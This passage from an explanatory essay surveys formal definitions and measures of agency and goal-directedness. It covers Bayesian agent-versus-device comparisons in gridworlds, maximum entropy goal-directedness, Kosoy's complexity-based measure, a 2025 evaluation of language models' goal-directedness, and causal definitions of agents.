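We can also compare the two descriptions by how much they compress the record of behaviour. A description that gives the record probability $p$ lets us store it in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so the description that predicts better also compresses better. Kenton and colleagues summarise the proposal as the view that an agent is a system whose behaviour an objective function can compress.

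### Agents that make mistakes

To calculate $\pi_u$, the observer works out which actions are best for the goal $u$ at each step. Orseau and colleagues model the agent as *ε-greedy*, which is common in reinforcement learning. It takes one of the best actions with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and one of the others with probability $\varepsilon$, choosing at random within each group. If the observer assumed that the agent always chose a best action, a single mistake would rule the goal out.

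The observer doesn't know $\varepsilon$, so the calculation averages over all values from 0 to 1, treating them as equally likely. If there are $A$ possible actions and $B_k$ of them are best at step $k$, the result is

$$\pi_u(a_{1:T}\mid o_{1:T})=\left(\prod_{\text{best}}\frac{1}{B_k}\right)\left(\prod_{\text{other}}\frac{1}{A-B_k}\right)\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{T^+}}$$

The first product runs over the $T^+$ steps at which the system took a best action, and the second over the remaining steps.

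Suppose there are four actions and only one is best at each of ten steps. A record with no mistakes gets a probability of 1/11, and a given record with two mistakes gets 1/4455. Guessing uniformly would give either record a probability of about one in a million, so the goal still helps to predict the system that makes two mistakes.

A goal predicts well mainly because it covers many situations at once. Suppose a pigeon chooses between two dishes ten times, with the grain on the left five times and on the right five times, and always goes to the grain. If its goal is to eat grain, the formula gives these choices a probability of 1/11. An observer who treats the pigeon as a device, without knowing beforehand how it reacts, must learn one reaction to grain on the left and another to grain on the right. If all reaction probabilities are equally likely at the start, each set of five choices has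 a probability of 1/6, so all ten have a probability of 1/36. The odds are 36 to 11 in favour of the agent, a probability of about 0.77.

This method can handle two of the trivial attributions. A reward of zero for everything makes all actions equally good, so this attribution spreads its probability over all of them and predicts no better than guessing. A utility function copied from the policy fits the behaviour perfectly, but the observer can give it a low weight because its description is so long.

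Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed reward is harder to exclude, because the average includes agents with $\varepsilon=1$, which always avoid the best action. Suppose an observer who uses this average watches a gardener ten times, and each time she waters dry soil or leaves wet soil alone. Under the ordinary reward, her behaviour has a probability of 1/11. Under the reversed reward, all ten of her actions are mistakes, and the probability is also 1/11. The observer may conclude that she is an agent without learning which of the two rewards she has. With more than two actions, her behaviour is less probable under the reversed reward, because that reward doesn't determine which of the wrong actions she will take.

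An ε-greedy agent also makes different mistakes from a person. A weak chess player overlooks deep threats but rarely gives away a queen for nothing, while an ε-greedy player is as likely to make one mistake as another. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, consider this proposal the closest to their own, but in their model of behaviour serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones.

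### AIXI in reverse

An observer who doesn't want to choose a list of goals can include every computable reward function $u$, with a weight of $2^{-\ell(u)}$, where $\ell(u)$ is its length in bits on the reference machine. Orseau and colleagues describe this as "inverting" AIXI, which starts with rewards and works out what to do. The observer instead starts with what the system did and, for each reward function, works out what AIXI would have done at each step to pursue that reward. Reward functions that are short and predict the actual behaviour well contribute most to $M_g$.

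Nobody can carry out this calculation either. The reference machine also affects the result in two ways. It sets the weights on environments, which determine what the agent believes, and the weights on rewards, which determine which goals are plausible.

### Four balloons in a maze

Orseau and colleagues tested a much simpler version in a *gridworld*, a maze made of square cells. A triangle moves up, down, left or right unless a wall is in the way, and red, green, blue and magenta balloons sit at fixed positions. The experimenters chose the triangle's moves themselves and then calculated which description predicted those moves better.

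The agent description had four equally weighted goals, one for each balloon. Under each goal, reaching its balloon gave a reward of 1 and everything else gave 0. Solving the maze for each goal gave the best moves from every cell, so the agent description assumed that the triangle knew the maze.

The devices reacted only to the kind of cell ahead (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and the triangle's last move. This gives 24 situations and $4^{24}$, or about $3\times10^{14}$, deterministic rules. One such rule is to keep going until there is a wall ahead and then turn. Devices could also sometimes depart from their rule, and all reaction probabilities were treated as equally likely at the start. If the triangle has met a situation $n$ times and made a certain move on $n_a$ of them, the device description predicts that move with probability $(n_a+1)/(n+4)$. The probability starts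 at 1/4 and rises to 7/10 after six identical reactions to that situation.

The table gives *negative log likelihoods*. If a description assigns the moves a probability $p$, its negative log likelihood is $\ln(1/p)$, so lower numbers mean better predictions. The odds in the last column follow from the difference between the other two columns.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
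| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | 290 million to 1 for device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 940 to 1 for agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | 98,000 to 1 for agent |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | 110 billion to 1 for device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 12 to 1 for device |

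To get the probability that the triangle going straight to the magenta balloon is an agent:

1. The device description gave its moves a probability of $e^{-18.16}$, or about $1.3\times10^{-8}$.
2. The agent description gave them $e^{-11.31}$, or about $1.2\times10^{-5}$.
3. The second is larger by a factor of $e^{18.16-11.31}=e^{6.85}$, or about 944.
4. Since the two descriptions started with equal probabilities, the probability of "agent" is $944/945$, or about 0.999.

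The paper's printed posterior for wall-following corresponds to a difference of 17.24, but the paper's likelihoods differ by 25.46. The triangle is almost certainly a device by either figure.

A rough calculation suggests why the device description does so well on circling. If a triangle met four situations six times each, and always reacted to each in the same way, the negative log likelihood would be 17.7, close to the reported 18.01. Guessing uniformly for 25 steps would give 34.7, so the four goals predicted the circling worse than guessing.

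The triangle's indirect route to the blue balloon is stronger evidence of agency than its direct route to the magenta one, even though the indirect route was 30 steps longer than necessary. Orseau and colleagues explain that the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon makes up for the poor route. A longer journey also includes more steps at which the better description can gain probability over the other. The probability of "agent" therefore measures how much evidence the observer has, not how well or how single-mindedly the system pursues its goal.

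The random triangle shows that a description can have a high probability and still fit the behaviour badly. The formula assigns a probability of 0.92 to the triangle being a device, but guessing uniformly for 100 steps would have scored 138.6, better than either description. The formula assumes that one of the two classes explains the behaviour, so it can't return "neither".

### Changing goals

People often change their minds halfway, so in another run the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it, and went to the green one. No single target balloon explains this route, so the agent description with one fixed goal fitted poorly. Its negative log likelihood was 92.14, against 64.49 for the device description, which puts the odds at about a trillion to 1 in favour of "device".

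Orseau and colleagues then used a *switching prior*, which allows the agent's goal to change during the run. The probability of a change at step $t$ is $1/(t+1)$, so changes become less likely over time. If the goal never changes, this prior worsens the agent description's score by at most $\ln(t+1)$, or about 4.6 after 100 steps. With this prior, the agent description scored 30.30, and the odds became about $7\times10^{14}$ to 1 in favour of "agent".

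The calculation also shows when the observer could have recognised the new goal. After the triangle turned away from the first balloon, its target was uncertain until it entered the middle corridor, when green became clearly the most probable target.

Allowing changes of goal seems reasonable, and the switching prior penalises each change, so not every wandering path looks purposeful. But the triangle made the same moves in both calculations. The observer went from nearly certain that it was a device to nearly certain that it was an agent by adding a kind of agent to the list.

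*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) notes that the method has only been tested in small gridworlds. Orseau and colleagues thought comparing its results with human judgements would be informative, but the experiments didn't do this.

### The stone, the thermostat and the Go network

Orseau and colleagues informally discuss three of Dennett's examples. One is a stone, which is better described as a device because Newton's laws predict its parabolic path and the goal of reaching the ground doesn't.

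The parabola can also be described as optimal. Of all the paths that would take the stone from one place to another in a given time, the stone follows the one that minimises a quantity called the action. But to use this description, we need to know where and when the stone will land, which is part of what we wanted to predict.

The device description of a thermostat, "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", and the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the setting", are about equally simple. If they also predict the same behaviour, watching the thermostat for longer can't separate them, and the probability of "agent" stays at its prior value. The choice of language is therefore important, because the invariance theorem allows description lengths to change by up to a constant when we change the reference machine. If such a change made one description 10 bits shorter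 relative to the other, the odds would change by a factor of 1,024.

This result is reasonable, since people disagree about the case. It would explain why Russell and Norvig call the thermostat an agent and Dretske doesn't, without implying that either side misunderstands how it works.

The description "it wants to win at Go" is far shorter than the list of weights in AlphaGo's policy network, so Orseau and colleagues conclude that there is a strong case for taking the intentional stance toward the network, even though it is entirely reactive. Its fixed weights and lack of search don't count against this, as long as the goal is a more concise way to predict its moves than the weights are.

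But the result may depend on how many moves the observer has seen. The network doesn't play perfectly, so the goal alone predicts its moves less accurately than the weights do. Suppose the weights take 100 million bits to write down, and each move takes 2 more bits to record when predicted from the goal than when predicted from the weights. After 50 million moves, those extra bits equal the length of the weights, and from then on the network is better described as a device. An opponent will never see that many moves, but an engineer who can run the network might.

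### Behaviour with too little to compress

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections. One is that when a system has very few possible behaviours, such as a single choice between two options, its policy is already as short as possible, so a description of its goal can't be shorter.

If the pigeon's grain is always in the left dish, there is only one situation to learn. The agent and device descriptions both give ten correct choices a probability of 1/11. The two remain equal however many times the pigeon chooses, so the probability of "agent" stays at 1/2. This may be the right answer for an observer who has seen only that behaviour, but it makes the method unhelpful for simple agents, because the pigeon could be just as hungry in both experiments.

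The other objection is that the method uses only the system's actual behaviour, so it may count something as an agent because that behaviour happens to be optimal. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a rock that fits a pipe and stops the water. They prefer to ask whether the system would behave differently if its actions had other effects.

Whether the rock counts as an agent depends on the list of devices. Suppose the rock can stay or move, and it stays put in all four trials at each of five water pressures. An agent description with the goal of blocking the pipe gives this behaviour a probability of 1/21. A device description that has to learn the reaction to each pressure separately gives it $(1/5)^5$, or 1/3125, so the odds are about 150 to 1 that the rock is an agent. If we add the device "stay put whatever happens" with a weight of 1/10, the device description gives at least 1/10,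 and the odds become about 2 to 1 that the rock is a device.

So a sensible list of devices deals with this rock, but the observer has to think of including the right device. The method also gives no reason to treat the rock differently from something that stays in the pipe because it is trying to stop the water, if both behave the same way in every condition the observer has seen.

### Choosing the goals and the devices

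In the gridworld, the experimenters chose the goals by hand. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that one might be tempted to say that the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but reply that it seems to lose its agency once we have the simple rule about turning. Avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals, though, so the reported odds show only that the triangle wasn't heading for a balloon, not whether the rule describes it better than that goal would. If that goal had been included, the triangle might have turned out much like the thermostat.

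The list of devices matters as much. The triangle that went straight to the magenta balloon was hard to predict as a device partly because the devices on the list couldn't detect a balloon more than one cell away. If each cell had a scent that grew stronger along the shortest route to the balloon, a device that moved towards the stronger scent would take the same path. A bacterium finds food in roughly this way. An observer who leaves such devices off the list will tend to call the bacterium an agent, while one who includes them may find it as hard to classify as the thermostat.

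McGregor and colleagues say their theorem challenges approaches such as this Bayesian one, because every deterministic policy is uniquely optimal for some beliefs and goal. Orseau and colleagues accept that any physical system can be described as an agent, and compare how well the descriptions work. Their comparison meets this challenge only if the weights favour good attributions over trivial ones. In the gridworld, the weights did so because the list of goals excluded the trivial ones.

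### Universal priors and the speed prior

One way to avoid choosing lists is to include every computable device and every computable goal, weighted by length. Some of these devices contain an *interpreter* for agents, a program that takes a description of a goal and works out what to do. For example, the interpreter combined with the goal "win at Go" is a device that plays Go. If the interpreter takes $c$ bits, describing any agent as a device takes at most about $c$ bits more than describing it as an agent.

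The odds in favour of "agent" therefore can't rise much above $2^c$, a limit that depends on the reference machine, however sophisticated the system is. If the interpreter were 10 bits long, no system could have odds much better than 1,000 to 1. This limit also undermines the argument about the Go network, because the shortest mechanical description of a good player might be a planner with a goal rather than a long list of weights.

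To weaken this effect, Orseau and colleagues suggest using Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* for devices, which takes into account how long a program runs as well as how long it is. Each doubling of the running time lowers a program's prior probability roughly as much as one extra bit of length. A device that plans by comparing every sequence of 30 left or right turns has about a billion sequences to check, which adds a penalty of about 30 bits. The agent description has no penalty for planning, so it can now have a much higher prior probability than the corresponding device.

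This can make everything look like an agent. Suppose a device has a 1,000-bit program and its running time adds 50 bits, for a total of 1,050. A utility function copied from the device's policy takes 1,005 bits, with nothing added for running time. The agent description's total is therefore 45 bits lower, even though the goal is trivial.

Orseau and colleagues propose to compensate by giving each goal a weight of, for example, $2^{-2\ell(u)}$ instead of $2^{-\ell(u)}$. The penalty for the copied utility function is then 2,010 bits, and the device description scores much better. The penalty for "Win at Go" would also double, but that goal is short, so the increase is small.

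The correction works in this example but not in every case. If a device has a 30-bit program and a running time that adds 50 bits, its total is 80. A utility function copied from it might take 35 bits, or 70 after doubling, so the trivial goal still has the lower total. The paper gives no argument for doubling the length rather than multiplying it by some other number.

Doubling also penalises genuine goals that have long descriptions. If a full description of what a person wants took 10,000 bits, the penalty under this prior would be 20,000 bits, and the person might be classified as a device. The gridworld experiments can't show how serious this problem is, because they used four short goals with equal weights, and neither a universal prior nor the speed prior.

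## Measuring how goal-directed a system is

Orseau and colleagues calculate the probability that a system is an agent. This treats agency as yes-or-no, so we can't use it to tell whether one mouse pursues cheese more consistently than another. With a measure of degree, we can compare the two mice and give the same person different scores for different tasks. We also don't have to choose a cut-off somewhere between the thermostat and the person.

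MacDermott and colleagues start from Dennett's idea that we may ascribe a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system by assuming it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

### Predicting a mouse

In their main example, a piece of cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves towards or away from it. Getting the cheese has utility 1 and missing it has utility −1. If the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, its expected utility is 0.6.

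Knowing that the mouse wants cheese doesn't tell us how good it is at getting it, so MEG considers every level of competence:

1. List the levels of expected utility that some policy could achieve. Here they run from −1 to 1.
2. For each level, find the most random policy that achieves it.
3. Score each of these policies by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to what the system actually does.
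4. Take the best score and subtract the score of a uniform guess.

The second step is needed because many policies achieve the same level of success. A mouse could get 0.6 by going to the cheese with probability 0.8 on either side. It could also get 0.6 by going to the cheese every time it is on the right and with probability 0.6 when it is on the left, but wanting cheese doesn't explain that bias towards the right. The usual measure of randomness is *entropy*, the average of minus the logarithm of each action's probability. It is 0.50 for the unbiased mouse and 0.34 for the biased one. Choosing the policy with the highest entropy means assuming nothing about the mouse beyond its goal and its level of success.

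Brian Ziebart extended this principle to sequences of decisions, under the name *maximum causal entropy*. Each action may depend only on what the system has observed so far. For a single decision, the most random policy gives each action a probability proportional to $e^{\beta v}$, where $v$ is the action's expected utility and $\beta$ measures how rational the system is. With $\beta=0$ the choice is uniform, and as $\beta$ grows the probability of the best action approaches 1. With $\beta=\ln 2$, the weights for getting and missing the cheese are 2 and 1/2, which gives the 0.8 probability of getting it. For several decisions, one calculates the values backwards from the last step.

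The table shows how well some of these policies predict the mouse that goes to the cheese with probability 0.8.

| Predicted chance of going to the cheese | Expected utility of the prediction | Average log score | Improvement on guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.53 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.50 | 0.19 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.54 | 0.15 |

The best prediction scores $0.8\ln 0.8+0.2\ln 0.2=-0.50$, and a uniform guess scores $\ln 0.5=-0.69$. The mouse's MEG is the difference, $-0.50+0.69=0.19$ nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms). If the mouse always went to the cheese, the best prediction would give that choice probability 1 and score 0, so the mouse's MEG would be 0.69 nats.

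In general, if the system chooses among $A$ actions at each step $t$,

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Bigl[\sum_t\Bigl(\ln\pi'(a_t\mid h_t)-\ln\tfrac{1}{A}\Bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\pi$ is the system's policy, $h_t$ is what it has observed by step $t$, and $\pi'$ ranges over the most random policies for the utility function $U$.

The mouse with a bias towards the right also has a MEG of 0.19, because the goal of getting cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. In general, once the goal and the task are fixed, MEG depends only on the expected utility that the system achieves. It measures how hard that performance would be to achieve by choosing at random.

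### Three properties and a reversal

Changing the units of utility doesn't change MEG. If we count the cheese as 2 and its absence as −2, the policy that achieved 0.6 now achieves 1.2, but it is still the most random policy that does so. The list of predictions is the same, so the best score is too. A simpler method would use the utility in the exponential formula with $\beta$ fixed at 1. The mouse that always gets the cheese would then have a log score of −0.13 in the original units and −0.018 in the doubled ones, so it would seem more goal-directed even though its behavior was the same.

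MEG lies between 0 and $\ln A$ per decision. It is never negative, because the uniform policy is always on the list. A system that chooses uniformly has a MEG of 0, because no prediction beats a uniform guess. The logarithm of a probability can't exceed 0, so the improvement over a uniform guess can't exceed $\ln A$ per decision. A system whose policy is the only optimal one reaches this limit, because no other policy achieves the same utility, so the prediction is always right.

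The limit for ten choices among four actions is $10\ln 4$, or about 13.9. MacDermott and colleagues interpret MEG as the amount of evidence that a policy is goal-directed rather than random, and a longer task provides more of it. Scores from different tasks are therefore hard to compare. Even for a single mouse, recording its heading as one of eight directions instead of two raises the limit from 0.69 to 2.08.

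The third property is that a system has zero MEG for anything it can't influence. Suppose a mouse always turns left when rain is coming. No policy affects the rain, so all policies have the same expected utility for the goal of making it rain, and the most random of them is uniform. The uniform guess is therefore the only prediction on the list, and the improvement is 0.

The argument about units also applies to negative multipliers, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese has a MEG of 0.69 for the goal of getting it, the same as a mouse that always succeeds. MacDermott and colleagues think this fits the idea of measuring how unlikely it is that a result is an accident, since missing the cheese every time by chance is as unlikely as getting it every time. They also suggest making the score negative whenever a system does worse than random. This gives a more natural answer, but it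 assumes that systems try to do well at their goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't establish this.

### When the goal is unknown

An observer may suspect that a system has a goal without knowing what it is. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that might be trying to change its users' preferences in an unknown direction. In such cases, the observer can calculate MEG for a class of utility functions and take the highest value. The observer can specify the class by choosing some *target variables* and including every utility function that depends only on them. If the target variable is whether the mouse gets the cheese, the units of utility don't matter, so the observer needs to check only three cases: the mouse prefers cheese, prefers no cheese, or is indifferent.

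Adding utility functions to the class can raise the maximum but never lower it. If the class includes functions of the system's own actions, every deterministic policy reaches the upper limit, because a trivial utility function can reward whatever the policy does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful. They avoid the problem by leaving the actions out of the target variables. But if an observer also leaves out what the system is pursuing, the system's MEG may be misleadingly low.

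The observer can miss goals that come from instructions. A taxi driver who goes to a different address with each passenger seems to have no preferred destination. The observer will notice the pattern only if the target variables include the address each passenger asked for.

However, an observer can sometimes detect a goal without following the consequences to the end. Suppose a farmer's work in spring affects the harvest only through the state of the field in June. We can turn any utility function for the harvest into one for the field by giving each state of the field the average utility of the harvests that follow it. Every policy has the same expected utility under both functions, so the farmer's MEG for the field is at least as high as for the harvest. This makes goals easier to detect, but it also means that a system may score high for something that is only a means to its goal.

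### Walking beside a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The player starts in the top left corner and tries to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row. With probability 0.3, wind blows the player one square further up than intended. The goal square gives a reward of 10, cliff squares give −10, and all others give −1.

One experiment used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four. Another kept the task the same and used policies that departed from the best action more often as a parameter $\varepsilon$ increased. Both experiments calculated each policy's MEG for the actual reward, then searched for the utility function with the highest MEG, using a small neural network to represent the utility of each grid position.

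| Policy | MEG for the actual reward | Highest MEG found |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal, 1 goal square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, 2 goal squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, 3 goal squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, 4 goal squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |
| $\varepsilon=0.1$ | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| $\varepsilon=0.3$ | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| $\varepsilon=0.5$ | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| $\varepsilon=0.9$ | 0.008 | 0.091 |

MEG for the actual reward mostly fell as the goal grew, though it rose slightly from three squares to four. With a larger goal, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence that a policy is pursuing the reward. The highest MEG found hardly changed, because the optimal policy kept heading for the nearest goal squares. A utility function that rewards only those squares is harder to score well on by chance.

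In the first row, the search found a lower value than the actual reward gives. If the network can represent that reward, the true maximum is at least 37.8, so the search failed to find the maximum. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their algorithm guarantees only a lower bound in such cases.

Small errors greatly reduced MEG for the actual reward, probably because a slip beside a cliff loses a lot of reward and MEG depends only on expected utility. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, the search found another utility function with a MEG more than ten times as high. So the goal that best predicts a system may differ from the one its designers used, and a high score for an unknown goal doesn't show that the system is pursuing what they intended.

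These experiments ran on a laptop, and nobody yet knows how well the method would work on much larger problems. The method also requires trying out other policies in the system's surroundings, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. The score depends on which situations the system meets, so two policies that differ only in their first move may lead to different parts of a maze and get very different scores.

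A more basic problem is that MEG compares a goal with only one alternative, random choice. If the rock in the pipe can either stay or move, staying is the only optimal policy for the goal of blocking the pipe. The rock therefore scores the maximum of 0.69, as the perfect mouse does, and MEG has no list of devices to which an observer could add a simpler explanation of the rock's behavior. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that testing a system under changed conditions might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this for later work.

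### Charging for the goal

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, proposes a measure that deals with the rock in a different way. It compares how hard it is to match a system's performance with how hard it is to describe the system's goal. A summary of one of her talks, on LessWrong, gives a version based on random policies. Draw a policy $\pi'$ at random and find the probability that it does at least as well as the system's policy $\pi$. The measure of agency for a goal $U$ is then

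$$-\log_2\Pr\bigl[U(\pi')\ge U(\pi)\bigr]-K(U)$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the utility function.

Suppose a mouse must choose left or right in each of ten mazes, and all 1,024 deterministic policies are equally likely. If the mouse finds the cheese in eight mazes, 56 policies do at least as well, so the probability of doing at least that well is 56/1024, or about 0.055, which corresponds to 4.2 bits. If "get the cheese" takes 3 bits to describe, the mouse scores $4.2-3=1.2$. A mouse that succeeds in all ten mazes scores $10-3=7$. A utility function copied from the mouse's choices has to list all ten of them, so it takes about 10 bits to describe and gives a score of about 0.

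Converted to bits, MEG for the same task is 2.8 for eight successes and 10 for ten. Before the deduction for the goal, the two measures are similar because both compare the mouse with one that chooses at random. They stay similar in longer tasks, with 80 successes in 100 mazes worth 30.7 bits by Kosoy's method and 27.8 by MEG.

Treating all policies as equally likely can give a high score for a trivial goal, though, as commenters on the summary noticed. Suppose a heater controller's rule is 8 bits long, and a utility function copied from the rule takes 10 bits. Over 1,000 steps, a random policy makes all the same choices with probability $2^{-1000}$, so the controller scores 1,000 − 10 = 990. Drawing policies from a prior that favours short programs fixes this. The controller's own rule then has a probability of about $2^{-8}$, so the first term is at most about 8 bits, and subtracting the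 10 bits for the utility function cancels it.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), the main definition doesn't use a random draw at all. It asks for the shortest program that does as well as the system:

$$g(\pi)=\sup_{U,M}\Bigl(\min_{\pi'}K(\pi')-K(U,M)\Bigr)$$

The minimum is over policies $\pi'$ whose expected utility, computed with the universal prior of a machine $M$, is at least as high as that of $\pi$. The observer looks for the goal $U$ and machine $M$ that maximize the difference, and $K(U,M)$ is the length of their shortest joint description. Kosoy keeps the version with random policies as a variant, but slightly prefers the shortest-program version because she can establish more about it. Whether the two always agree to within a constant is an open problem.

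The definition penalizes complexity in beliefs as well as goals, because the machine $M$ determines the system's prior. Attributing to a stone the belief that any wrong move leads to doom therefore doesn't make it count as goal-directed. That prior has to contain a description of the stone's policy, so it adds about as much complexity as it explains. Attributing a zero reward also fails, because a very short program does equally well at it. Attributing a reversed goal fails for a similar reason, because a program can easily do better at getting the cheese than a system that avoids it.

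Kosoy notes that the score is at most the length of the shortest program for the system's policy, plus a constant. We can think of the score as the number of bits in the policy that contribute to its agency. Changing the reference machine changes the score by at most a constant, but it can change Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence almost completely. AIXI has an infinite score because no computable policy does as well.

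The rock scores about 0, because "stay put" is at least as short as any description of a goal that would explain its behavior. The thermostat probably does too. The bacterium also follows a short rule, so its score can't be high either. The measure therefore gives little support to the view that a bacterium is more of an agent than a thermostat.

A more serious problem is that short programs can be very good at planning, so the kind of interpreter that limits Orseau and colleagues' odds limits this measure too. If a general planner takes 500 bits, and stating how long to run it takes 20 more, then a system that this planner could match at any goal scores at most about 520, even if the planner would need longer than the age of the universe to match it.

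Kosoy expects to replace the universal prior and program length with versions that take computing resources into account. That should help, as the speed prior does for devices, but the new measure will have to specify how much computing time counts as equal to a given amount of program length.

Penalising complexity may also lead an observer to the wrong goal. A commenter on the summary of Kosoy's talk compared happiness, as measured by certain chemical states in the brain, with what people would value if they were much wiser. An ordinary person's behaviour may serve both goals about equally well, so the chemical goal would score higher because it is simpler. Kosoy is more optimistic. She accepts that a rock has no canonical utility function, but expects the utility function of a strongly agentic system to be fairly well determined. Her first precise conjecture to this effect was false as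 stated, though other versions might be true.

### Language models with a given goal

Kosoy's measure is incomputable, and MEG has been calculated only for small problems, so neither is ready for use on large language models. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. It objects that earlier measures, including MEG, don't separate this propensity from capability. The objection seems right about MEG for a known goal. That measure depends only on expected utility, so a weak player doing its best scores lower than a strong player who isn't trying very hard.

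Their formula is

$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R-R_0}{R_c-R_0}$$

where $R$ is the model's average performance, $R_0$ is that of random choices, and $R_c$ is the best performance possible with the model's capabilities. A model that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1, and a model that does no better than chance scores 0.

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but builds towers of 16.5 cm, it achieves 1.5 cm of the 2 cm it could gain over random choice, and scores $1.5/2=0.75$. A model that measures less accurately, can reach only 16 cm, and builds towers of 16 cm scores 1, even though its towers are shorter.

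To estimate $R_c$, Everitt and colleagues split each task into parts and tested the model on each part separately. For the tower task, they asked it to estimate the height of one block from noisy measurements, which it could repeat as often as it liked. They recorded its errors, then simulated 10,000 attempts in which a builder made errors of the same size and always chose the two blocks that seemed tallest. The full study had four tasks:

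- Information gathering: measure the blocks and build the tallest two-block tower.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible.
- Plan and execute: build the two equal towers step by step, with a 20% chance that an action changes to a random one and a 20% chance that an extract from Wikipedia interrupts the task.
- Combined: do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

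They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with three, four and five blocks and 30 runs of each setting. Most of the models were not fully goal-directed, even on these modest tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Both appeared to fall slightly short on information gathering and the combined task, but the difference was too small to be certain. When estimating heights was only one part of the task, the models often took too few measurements. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts intended to motivate the models made only a moderate difference.

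The method works only if the separate tests show what a model can do. If a model also makes little effort when estimating a single height, the researchers will underestimate its capability and overestimate its goal-directedness. They also excluded runs that a model failed to finish in a reasonable number of steps, which may have made some of the smaller models look better than they are. The study doesn't cover reasoning models systematically because they often invented the environment's replies. Developers have since replaced all eight of the models it covers.

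Everitt and colleagues compared their measure with persistence, which psychologists use to study motivation in people. In one test, a tower of 15 blocks collapsed when it reached a certain height, and the model could try again or give up. They found their measure consistent with such tests, but noted that a language model can get stuck repeating the same output, so a model that takes a hundred measurements may be in a loop rather than being careful.

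*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also warns that an agent may fail consistently because it lacks capability rather than because its behaviour is not goal-directed. Its experiments first tested an agent's capabilities, then altered its environment and gave it tasks with several goals. The agent's behaviour changed with the difficulty of the task and with irrelevant cues that looked like goals. It was robust to changes that did not affect difficulty, and to tasks in which the agent had to achieve one thing to achieve another.

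The same work also used *probes*, small models trained to read a chosen piece of information from a network's internal activity, to test whether that activity contained information about the goal before and after the agent reasoned. Probes could reveal things that behaviour doesn't, such as whether an agent that fails still represented where it was supposed to go. But a researcher has to decide which information to look for.

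Both studies therefore measure how well a model pursues a specified goal. In Everitt and colleagues' experiments, the prompt states the goal and the researchers score the model against it. A model that pursued a different goal would get a low score, and so would one that pursued no goal. To tell these two models apart, an observer would need something like MEG for an unknown goal, with target variables outside the model's own text, such as the final arrangement of the blocks.

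## Agents as systems that would adapt if their actions had other effects

A rock that blocks a pipe and a mouse that always finds the cheese can both get the maximum score on MEG, because both do as well as possible in the conditions where the observer measures them. But if those conditions change, the mouse will adapt and the rock won't. The mouse will soon start going somewhere else if someone moves the cheese, whereas the rock does nothing to stop water getting past if someone widens the pipe.

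*Discovering Agents*, by Kenton and colleagues (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2023), turns this difference into a definition. It proposes that a system is an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. This is a version of Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent. For example, a firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

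The definition also helps classify the pigeon whose grain is always in the left dish. Its behaviour is so simple that describing it in terms of a goal is no shorter, so Orseau and colleagues' method can't classify it. But an experimenter can start putting the grain in the right dish and see whether the pigeon changes sides.

### Causal models and mechanisms

A *causal model* lists some variables and gives a rule for how each one depends on its direct causes. We can draw it as a diagram with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, or replaces its rule, and leaves the other rules alone. Interventions show which way the arrows point. For example, turning on a sprinkler wets the grass, but wetting the grass with a hose doesn't turn on the sprinkler, so the arrow goes from the sprinkler to the grass.

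Kenton and colleagues treat each rule as a variable too. This *mechanism variable* determines how an ordinary variable depends on its causes. The model can then have arrows between mechanism variables, showing that one rule would change if another did.

Researchers who study causation often assume there are no such arrows. For example, the physical law that relates altitude to temperature is the same in a mountainous country as in a flat one. An agent violates this assumption because the rule it follows depends on what its actions cause.

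### A mouse on ice

In Kenton and colleagues' main example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so with probability 0.25 the mouse slips and ends up on the side it didn't choose. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9.

The ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its final position, and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice, and the probability that the cheese is on the right.

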